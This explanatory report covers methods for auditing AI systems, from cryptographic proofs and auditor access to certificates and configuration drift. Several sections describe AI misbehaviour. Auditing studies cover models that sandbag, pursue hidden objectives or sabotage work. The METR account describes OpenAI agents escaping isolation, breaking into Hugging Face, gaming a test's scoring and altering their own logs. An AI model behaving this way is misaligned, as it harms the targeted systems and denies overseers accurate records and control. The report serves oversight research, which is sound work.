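Godinot and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the effort needed to deceive the auditor, but the theorem gives a sufficient number of alterations, and fewer may be enough. In this example, a company that accepts a roughly even chance of passing would need only ten. That is again 0.5% of the answers, so the known-answer questions would expose the company no more often than before. The protocol therefore deters such a company less than one that must be sure of passing.

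Godinot and colleagues trained models on credit card default records, the COMPAS data and social media posts labelled for hate speech. They set the permitted gap at half the real one and calculated how often the auditor would detect an attempt to hide the difference. The table gives their results for 50 known-answer questions.

| Data and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden questions | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden questions |
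|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection often roughly doubled, but much of that increase follows from the set-up. In all seven of Godinot and colleagues' comparisons, the permitted gap was smaller than the room to spare, so they assumed that the company would erase the whole gap when it could not see the questions and only half of it when it could. The percentages were also calculated from formulas, and nobody tried to deceive a real auditor. Detection was hopeless for the hate speech data because the gap was under one point and the smaller language group made up only 8% of the posts. Auditors should therefore draw a balanced sample where they can.

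The cryptography takes little computing time. Once the company has prepared the table, fetching one answer takes about a millisecond from a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. The company does not have to change its model, but it does have to run it on 2,000 applications instead of 400. A bigger weakness is that the protocol does not verify that the committed answers came from the model used on real applicants. The company also knows the whole candidate set, and if that set does not resemble real applicants, the auditor learns little from a pass about how the model treats them.

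### A second source of answers

An auditor can get around the single-source limit by comparing the official answers with outputs that ordinary users receive, such as those that users donate or that the auditor collects through the public website. The two sources rarely match exactly. For example, the hiring company's audit interface might have a field for the applicant's sex, while the public form has only a name field.

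Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that an auditor can detect altered answers by comparing two sources that match imperfectly, if the auditor knows how often the sources would disagree for an honest company. They guessed sex from the endings of French first names and were right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, 127 comparisons would produce about seven mismatches even if the company altered nothing, so only a count clearly above seven is evidence of alteration. They simulated an audit of a simple income-prediction model that treated women much worse than men. When the auditor used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks, it had a 70% chance of detecting the smallest alteration that would let the model pass. About 340 cross-checks brought the chance close to 100% but made the measurement of fairness less precise.

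The method assumes that the second source is genuine, meaning that the company does not single out the auditor's visits to the public site. The expected rate of mismatches must also come from an independent source, such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure could make any alteration look like ordinary error.

The simulation was small, but researchers have already made this kind of comparison on some of the largest platforms. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, some found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one, and others found inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. A discrepancy does not prove deceit, because it may come from a technical fault, but it gives the auditor reason not to rely on the official data.

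### What the auditor already knows

An auditor without a second source may still know enough about the task to recognise implausible answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect examples with known correct answers and compare the company's answers with them. Altering answers to make an unfair model look fair usually adds mistakes, so the auditor suspects manipulation if the error rate is higher than a competent model's would be.

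The auditor has to keep the examples private, because Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proved that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. They also assume the company's real model is about as accurate as the auditor expects. Otherwise, the test would flag an honest company whose model is less accurate.

They tried the method on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities, with up to 5,000 questions. For the easiest task, deciding whether the person in a photograph was smiling, the amount of unfairness a company could hide fell to zero as the number of questions grew. In most of the other tests, a company could still hide some unfairness even at 5,000 questions, because competent models make more mistakes on harder tasks and altered answers are difficult to distinguish from those mistakes. The tests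 used small models and standard datasets, not live systems. Hiring would probably be a hard case, since experienced recruiters disagree about who is qualified.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove, without revealing secret data, that a computation on that data gave a stated result. An auditor can therefore check the calculation without taking the company's word for it or being given its model.

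Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built an audit on this idea in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The company first publishes commitments to its training data and weights, which, like the hashes used in code review, prevent it from substituting others later. It also provides a proof that training on that data produced those weights. The auditor then chooses a function to compute, such as a search of the training data for copyrighted pictures. The company runs the function on the committed data and weights and publishes the result with a second proof. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds.

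Producing a proof is much slower. In 2024, proving a single training step on one image took up to 328 seconds. The complete audits used small models. A copyright check on 1,020 pictures of flowers cost $108, and retraining a film recommender to see how its recommendations would change cost $8,456. The method reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect whether someone tampered with the training data before the company committed to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points to a related gap in proofs of group fairness, which are only as good as the reference dataset they use.

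Proofs about individual answers have since become possible for models of realistic size. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and keeps the weights hidden. The overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

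FlashProve works on 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks only one of them. It does not check the random sampling that chatbots commonly use to choose their words. Sable, Solberg's own system, covers a whole reply, including the sampling, for models of about 32 billion parameters. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and roughly 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

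Both systems prove that an output came from a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A company therefore has to serve the converted version to its users, or the proof will be about a slightly different model from the one they use.

Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes work in this area as prototypes. An auditor could now ask a frontier developer to prove which model produced an answer, but not yet what data that model learned from.

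Even a perfect proof shows only that an answer came from the model the company committed to. To learn whether users get the same model, the auditor would need either proofs for a random sample of users' replies, checked against the same commitment, or hardware attestation of the servers that produced them. The proof also doesn't cover any filters and instructions around the model unless the company commits to those too.

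These protections all guard against cheating by the auditee. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier work on manipulated audits assumes the auditor is honest, and examines what happens when a platform acts through a colluding auditor. Such an auditor could leave out the known-answer questions or falsely report that every proof was valid.

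## What access to weights, records and staff adds

An auditor who can prove that a system's answers are genuine still has only the answers to examine. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to also have the model's weights and internal calculations, as well as the code, data, documents and internal test results.

### Why answers may not be enough

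Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the texts a language model might receive, so an auditor who can only query it has to guess which ones matter. Queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and they are especially poor at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

Access to a model's weights lets an auditor search for failures much more efficiently. The auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, then repeatedly make the change that brings the model closest to failing. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an openly available model and trying the resulting inputs on the two closed models.

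A model's internal activity may also contain information about the user. If a company claims that its chatbot does not pander to users' politics, test conversations can show only that it did not do so in the cases tried. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the activity contained no such information, the model could not tailor its answers to the user's politics. But the classifier may be too simple to find the information even if it is there, and finding it would not prove that the model uses it.

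An auditor who can train the model further can look for abilities it doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. An auditor who sees only the refusals therefore learns little about what the model could do if someone stole the weights or if customers could retrain it.

The last part of the argument is about access to what surrounds the model, such as filters, test results and training data. An auditor who queries a finished product cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. With the company's own test results, the auditor can concentrate on what the company did not test. Auditors can also use training data to find where a problem began. Researchers examining widely used datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks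 had missed.

These premises support deeper access mainly for claims that something is absent, such as a backdoor or a dangerous ability, and less for claims that a single counterexample would refute. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also points out advantages of black-box access, which works for any kind of model, carries less risk and, if the answers are genuine, shows how the system behaves in practice.

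### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies worry that auditors could leak trade secrets, or even the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that the weights can stay on the developer's servers, and that financial auditors already handle confidential information under contractual and legal obligations. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. Even if that is true, auditors could still add to the risk that companies already accept from employees.

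Companies also have less respectable reasons to refuse access. An auditor might find poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the company's reputation or make it legally liable. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

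Cost is a stronger objection to deeper access. Studying a model's internals requires specialists, and recent experiments suggest that it often yields less than cheaper methods. An auditor can limit the expense by starting with queries to the model and requesting further access only when it is needed to check a claim.

### How much access outsiders now have

At the start of 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box, with limited documentation. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, the METR and Apollo Research projects gave outsiders access to unreleased models and confidential information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and model versions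 without safeguards where appropriate.

Nobody has settled what counts as "sufficient" access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access decisions as ad hoc. Some companies have allowed outsiders almost no access to their non-public models.

### Finding planted faults

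Researchers can measure how well an audit method works by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors who do not know about it to investigate.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to hide an objective and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the scoring system used to train chatbots, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model began to produce whatever it had learned the scoring system would reward, including behaviour the researchers had not directly trained. They also trained it not to admit this. Three teams received the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable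 concepts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The result is consistent with deeper access helping auditors, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. An auditor looking for a fault that arose by accident would probably find no such documents.

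*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem, which was to detect models that conceal an ability during a test. Such concealment, called sandbagging, could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. One team prepared five models. Two performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and checking the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbagging. The internal checks pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

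The auditing team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore its full performance. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. An auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do could still train it this way before measuring it, without needing to decide whether it was sandbagging.

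Automated auditors can run such tests many times. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of one open model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

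The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another AI model write varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the most effective training against confession.

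These figures count against the idea that white-box access automatically makes an audit better, but the agent also failed to use some of the evidence it had. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out concepts related to programming competitions, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such tools better. The most successful tools also required control over the raw text given to the model, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

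Human review still improved on automated auditing in a test at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and compared them with two benign models. An automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always noted the sabotage in individual conversations, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

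The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the researcher was an Anthropic employee who has a similar role in the company's real audits. The models also mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic's own work. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models would be hard to distinguish from benign ones without data on that work. An outside auditor would have to get that data from the company.

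Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. They may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the auditors had no written reasoning about it to read. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they do not give the probability that an audit would find a real fault in a frontier model. Even when an audit finds nothing, the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

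### Evidence from the organisation

An auditor needs organisational evidence to find out whether the hiring company delayed an update after a bad test result, or who decided to release it anyway, because the weights don't contain this information. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to examine organisational evidence in some depth from their second assurance level upwards.

Decision records show what people knew and when. If a manager approved a hiring model's release on 1 March and the bias test finished on 3 March, the result cannot have influenced the decision. Records timestamped automatically when they were created are better evidence than a summary written for the audit.

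If an incident log is empty, there may have been no incidents, or nobody may have recorded them. The auditor can compare the log with customer complaints and engineers' repair requests, which people wrote for other purposes. A serious complaint with no matching entry shows that the log is incomplete.

Interviews help the auditor interpret records and find missing ones. The auditor might separately ask an engineer, a manager and a support worker who can switch off the career-gap filter. If their answers differ, the permission settings should show who is right. Staff may be afraid to criticise their employer, so it helps if the auditor can use records to confirm what they say without naming them.

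Records of computing use can reveal work that the developer did not mention. A developer that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days has 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose its records assign 14 million to training, 5 million to serving customers, and 1 million to maintenance and idle time. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours would keep every chip busy for almost a week. They could reflect a bookkeeping error or an undisclosed training run. This method covers only the chips the auditor knows about, so the auditor also needs the bills for any chips the developer rents.

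Auditors can check a company's own tests by repeating a random sample of them. Suppose the company supplies 200 test results and the auditor repeats 20. If 20 of the 200 are wrong, the sample will include at least one wrong result about 89% of the time. If only four are wrong, the chance falls to about 35%. The auditor, rather than the company, has to choose the sample from a complete list of the tests.

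An outsider who reviews only a developer's risk report has a narrower task. METR could criticise the survey in Anthropic's 2026 report on automated research, but it would have needed records of the work itself to measure how much the model had helped. Anthropic's earlier pilot report on sabotage, which METR also reviewed, relied partly on the company's own audits of its models. The experiment by Treutlein and colleagues later provided some evidence of how reliable those audits were, though only for models that did not hide that they were saboteurs.

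### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work over three visits.

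OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI several times gave them more data at their request. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

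To reconstruct events, the investigators matched messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. To test whether the records were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

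The investigators corrected some of their early conclusions after receiving more data. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were not a fair sample of the agents involved. For the third visit, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected because they mentioned the place where the agents left messages. The investigators learned only on that visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

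METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious alterations, but could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to ask whether the agents could have changed their own logs, as well as whether the company did.

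The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident of detecting lies.

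The investigators could read what the main model had done, but they could not test how it would behave under different conditions because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI told them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no evidence to the contrary, but they had no independent copy to check them against. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. An investigation that also covered the causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

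OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. METR also admitted that it had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations.

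The account of what the agents did is well supported, because messages and transcripts could be checked against each other, but the account of their motives is weaker because it depends more on another model's summaries of their reasoning. Someone who could only query OpenAI's public products could not have established either, because the main model was never public.

### Giving auditors access securely

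The simplest way to protect weights during an audit is to leave them in place and have the auditor work on site. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities.

A company can set up a clean room, an isolated workspace where auditors can use weights and confidential records but cannot copy them out. Company staff check any notes the auditors want to take with them. This protects trade secrets, but it could also let the company hold back an embarrassing finding, so someone independent should settle disputes about what the auditors may take.

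Auditors can also work remotely by sending instructions for the company's computers to run on the model, perhaps after developing their tests on a mock model. The company has to be careful about what it returns, because the model's internal activity can reveal its weights. Suppose one part of a model multiplies a list of 8,000 numbers by a table of weights. Anyone who sees both the list and the result for 8,000 sufficiently different inputs can calculate every weight in the table.

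Protected hardware can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and without showing the company the tests. The company encrypts the weights, the auditor encrypts the tests, and both send them to a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed part of a chip. The chip decrypts them, runs the tests and releases only the agreed results. Hardware attestation lets both sides check which program the chip is running. This approach works better for tests that the auditor can write in advance than for open-ended exploration. An attacker may still be able to infer secrets from signals such as timing.

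The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026, matches these protections to particular risks. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The table shows the risks the report rates as high for five kinds of access.

| Access | Risks rated high | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Bypassing safeguards | Patterns in the model's refusals show how to get around them |
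| Reading weights and internal activity | Theft; accidental exposure | Someone leaves the weights in badly configured cloud storage |
| Changing weights or safeguards | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts the audit | An intruder adds a backdoor |
| Training data and methods | Copying the model's capabilities; accidental exposure | A competitor learns how the company trained the model |
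| Test results | Accidental exposure | Outsiders learn of weaknesses the company has not repaired |

The ratings are expert judgements, and most of the incidents behind them did not involve auditors. The incident closest to auditor access happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to hand out copies, but it is little evidence of the risk of letting auditors use weights on the developer's own servers. Google supported the RUSI project, and its report does not cover access by government regulators.

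Hurel and colleagues recommend using a common vocabulary for levels of access, setting shared standards for granting and revoking it, and regularly revising the ratings as evidence from real audits accumulates. The controls they propose include workspaces that block exports, logs of each session, security screening, and passwords that expire automatically.

They recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, but this could weaken an audit, because an auditor without the evidence cannot easily defend a disputed finding or correct a mistake. The company could instead keep a sealed copy of the data while the auditor keeps a hash of it to detect any later change.

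## What a certificate says and when it stops being true

Most people who rely on an audit never see the evidence behind it. An employer buying the hiring model may get only a certificate.

### The contents of a certificate

A complete certificate might state that a named certification body assessed version 4.2 of a hiring model in March 2026, with the settings listed in an annex, and found that it met a named edition of a standard. It would also give an expiry date, such as March 2029. If the certificate left out the version number, the company selling the model could show it to an employer buying version 5.0, which the assessment didn't cover.

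In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, only a third party can certify. A company that makes the same statement about its own product issues a declaration.

The expiry date sets how long the company may use the certificate, usually on condition that it reports important changes. The certification body examined the model in March 2026, so it has no evidence about the model's behaviour in 2028, even though the certificate is valid until then.

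### Products and management systems

A product certificate covers a particular version of a product, while a management system certificate covers how an organisation runs its work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for correcting mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems.

To certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, auditors first review its documents and readiness, then check whether staff follow the procedures. A company that passes normally receives a three-year certificate. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system, and do a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

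At the hiring company, an auditor might pick ten updates and confirm that staff assessed each one's risks and that the right manager approved it. The certificate would not show that the model treats men and women alike, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the difference between their selection rates. The certificate might not even cover the hiring model, since the company chooses which activities to include.

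A management system certificate can remain valid when the company replaces its model, as long as the company follows its procedures. A product certificate gives an employer more direct evidence about the model, but a single update to the model can make the certificate out of date.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. A provider is usually the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The assessment covers the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains who carries out the assessment. The table combines these rules with the dates in the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

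| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems whose provider fully applied the official standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
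| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess AI systems under the EU AI Act. In seven of the eight areas the Act lists, including employment, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it meets the Act's requirements. The EU's CE mark on hiring software therefore does not show that an outsider has examined it. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

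Under Article 44 of the Act, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. The body can renew it after a reassessment. A provider's own declaration has no expiry date, though the provider must keep it up to date.

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. A provider that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore keep selling identical copies to private employers without a conformity assessment.

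The provider must assess the system again after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

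CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks these changes would probably be substantial, which would make the retailer the new provider. It finds other changes harder to classify:

- using the software for every job the retailer advertises
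- retraining it on the latest 12 months of applications
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu
- replacing the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version.

Whether a change requires a new assessment depends partly on what the provider wrote in the first one, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. A plan that allowed "newer models of similar accuracy" might cover a replacement that nobody had built or tested yet. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A useful plan would also set limits, such as allowing monthly retraining only while women's selection rate stays above 80% of men's.

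The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether an untested change counts as a substantial modification. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. A provider that replaced a model without retesting it could more easily deny having made a substantial modification under the definition than under the recital. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

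General-purpose chatbots are even harder, because they usually have no initial assessment to compare them with. A company that builds one into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. CERRE considers the case less clear when recruiters merely ask their office chatbot to summarise or compare CVs.

### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is the build-up of changes to the tools, filters and settings around a model until the system no longer matches the one that was assessed. It can happen even if the model's weights don't change.

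Suppose a certification body assesses the hiring system in March against a standard with three requirements. The system must judge applicants only on their applications, a filter must remove at least 95% of references to health from the summaries that recruiters read, and women's selection rate must be at least 80% of men's. In the tests, the filter removes 98% of the references, and the model selects 40% of men and 36% of women, so women's rate is 90% of men's. The certificate records a hash of the model's weights, which stays the same throughout the year.

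In April the company adds a web search tool so the model can look up applicants' former employers. The system now also judges applicants on whatever the search returns, so it no longer meets the requirement to use only their applications. The filter and the selection rates may still be acceptable, but nobody has tested them with text from the web, which could include an applicant's posts about an illness or a pregnancy.

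In June recruiters complain that the filter deletes harmless sentences. The filter scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to mention health and deletes those scoring 0.3 or more. The company raises this cut-off to 0.7 in a settings file, and the filter now catches only 85% of health references, below the required 95%. If it receives 1,000 of them a month, 150 reach recruiters instead of 20.

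In September the company cuts costs by sending 40% of applications, chosen at random, to a cheaper model, which selects 40% of men but only 24% of women. Women's overall selection rate becomes

0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 24% = 31.2%

The men's rate is still 40%, so the ratio is 0.78 and the system fails the last requirement too. An auditor who retested the certified model would still measure 0.9 and find that its hash matched the certificate. The company could raise the ratio to at least 0.8 by sending no more than a third of applications to the cheaper model. If that share varies with demand, the system could pass in a quiet week and fail in a busy one.

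By September every statement on the certificate about how the system behaves is false, although the certificate has not expired and the certified model has not changed. The company might have treated all three changes as routine updates, because only repeating the tests would have revealed the failures. CERRE suggests that EU guidance should list added tools and reconfigured filters among the changes that can affect compliance.

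A certificate can also become misleading even when nobody changes the certified system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something slightly different from those in its own tests, and it may perform worse. Each system has its own assessment, but none covers the two working together.

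Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. In autumn 2026 leading developers were releasing new models weeks apart. A vendor that moved its product to a new model every two months would use 24 models during a four-year certificate. An audit that takes several months may finish after the developer has replaced the model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding lapse automatically when any of its conditions is no longer met. The hiring certificate could list the permitted tools, the filter's cut-off, and the models that may score applicants. The finding that the system used only applications would then have lapsed in April, if someone had noticed the new tool.

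### How a standard's wording decides what passes

A certificate can mean little even if the system never changes, because it shows only that the requirements of a standard were met. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in American crime laboratories. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out how laboratories should validate DNA-matching software before using it in criminal cases. The paper compared the standard with five validation reports on STRmix from four laboratories, more than 280 pages in all.

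Jin and colleagues call these validations audits, although the laboratories were checking software for their own use and some reports suggest that the developer did part of the work. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only the Maryland State Police claim that theirs complies with it. Jin and colleagues found that all five could count as compliant if each ambiguous requirement was read as permissively as possible.

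| What the standard requires | What could be enough | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report some results, without first saying what would be acceptable | Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software performed "as expected" |
| "Consider" the effect of misjudging how many people's DNA is in a sample | Change the number and see whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls | Laboratories did not have to measure how many wrong results this caused |
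| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test two samples | Maryland tested precision on one four-person sample; New York used eight samples in 2021 |
| Use samples that represent the range of intended casework | Claim that the software suits the laboratory's work | No laboratory stated its intended range |

In New York's 2021 validation, analysts underestimated the number of contributors for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some false negatives followed. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst working on a crime-scene sample does not know. Their results therefore come from easier conditions than those in casework.

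The most serious omission is that the standard never defines "limitations" or requires a laboratory to state any, even though its own fact sheet says validation should establish the range of DNA profiles for which the software works well. None of the five reports used the errors it found to rule out a type of sample. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and a Colorado report responded to several false negatives by advising analysts to be cautious.

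The study shows how little the standard's wording requires. It does not show that STRmix is unreliable or that an official assessor would have passed all five reports. The sample is also small, since about 90 US laboratories use the software. Two members of the team often testify as experts in such cases. One is Nathaniel Adams, who found the hidden function in New York's earlier program. But the finding rests mainly on the standard's wording, which anyone can check.

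In 2023 the trial judge in *United States v. Anderson* counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting DNA software evidence. If a judge takes compliance to mean that a laboratory has found the software's limits, a vague standard can make weak evidence look stronger than it would without a standard.

Jin and colleagues want each laboratory to state its expectations in a form that the results could contradict, but they do not want every laboratory to use the same threshold. A standard that tells laboratories to "address" sensitivity could instead require them to set a maximum false negative rate for each number of contributors before testing, and to stop using the software on any kind of mixture for which the rate exceeded that maximum. The same change would improve a hiring standard that told companies to "consider" bias, which a company could do without testing anything.

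### When a certificate is enough

Certificates are cheap because many customers can share one assessment. If an assessment costs $100,000 and 500 employers rely on it, each employer's share is $200. The certification body can also run far more test applications than a small employer receives, which makes its estimates more precise.

A common standard also makes products easier to compare. An employer choosing between two hiring systems can check whether both met the same limit on the same test, instead of relying on brochures that define fairness differently. The employer can then make the certificate a condition of the contract and reserve the right to cancel if the certificate lapses.

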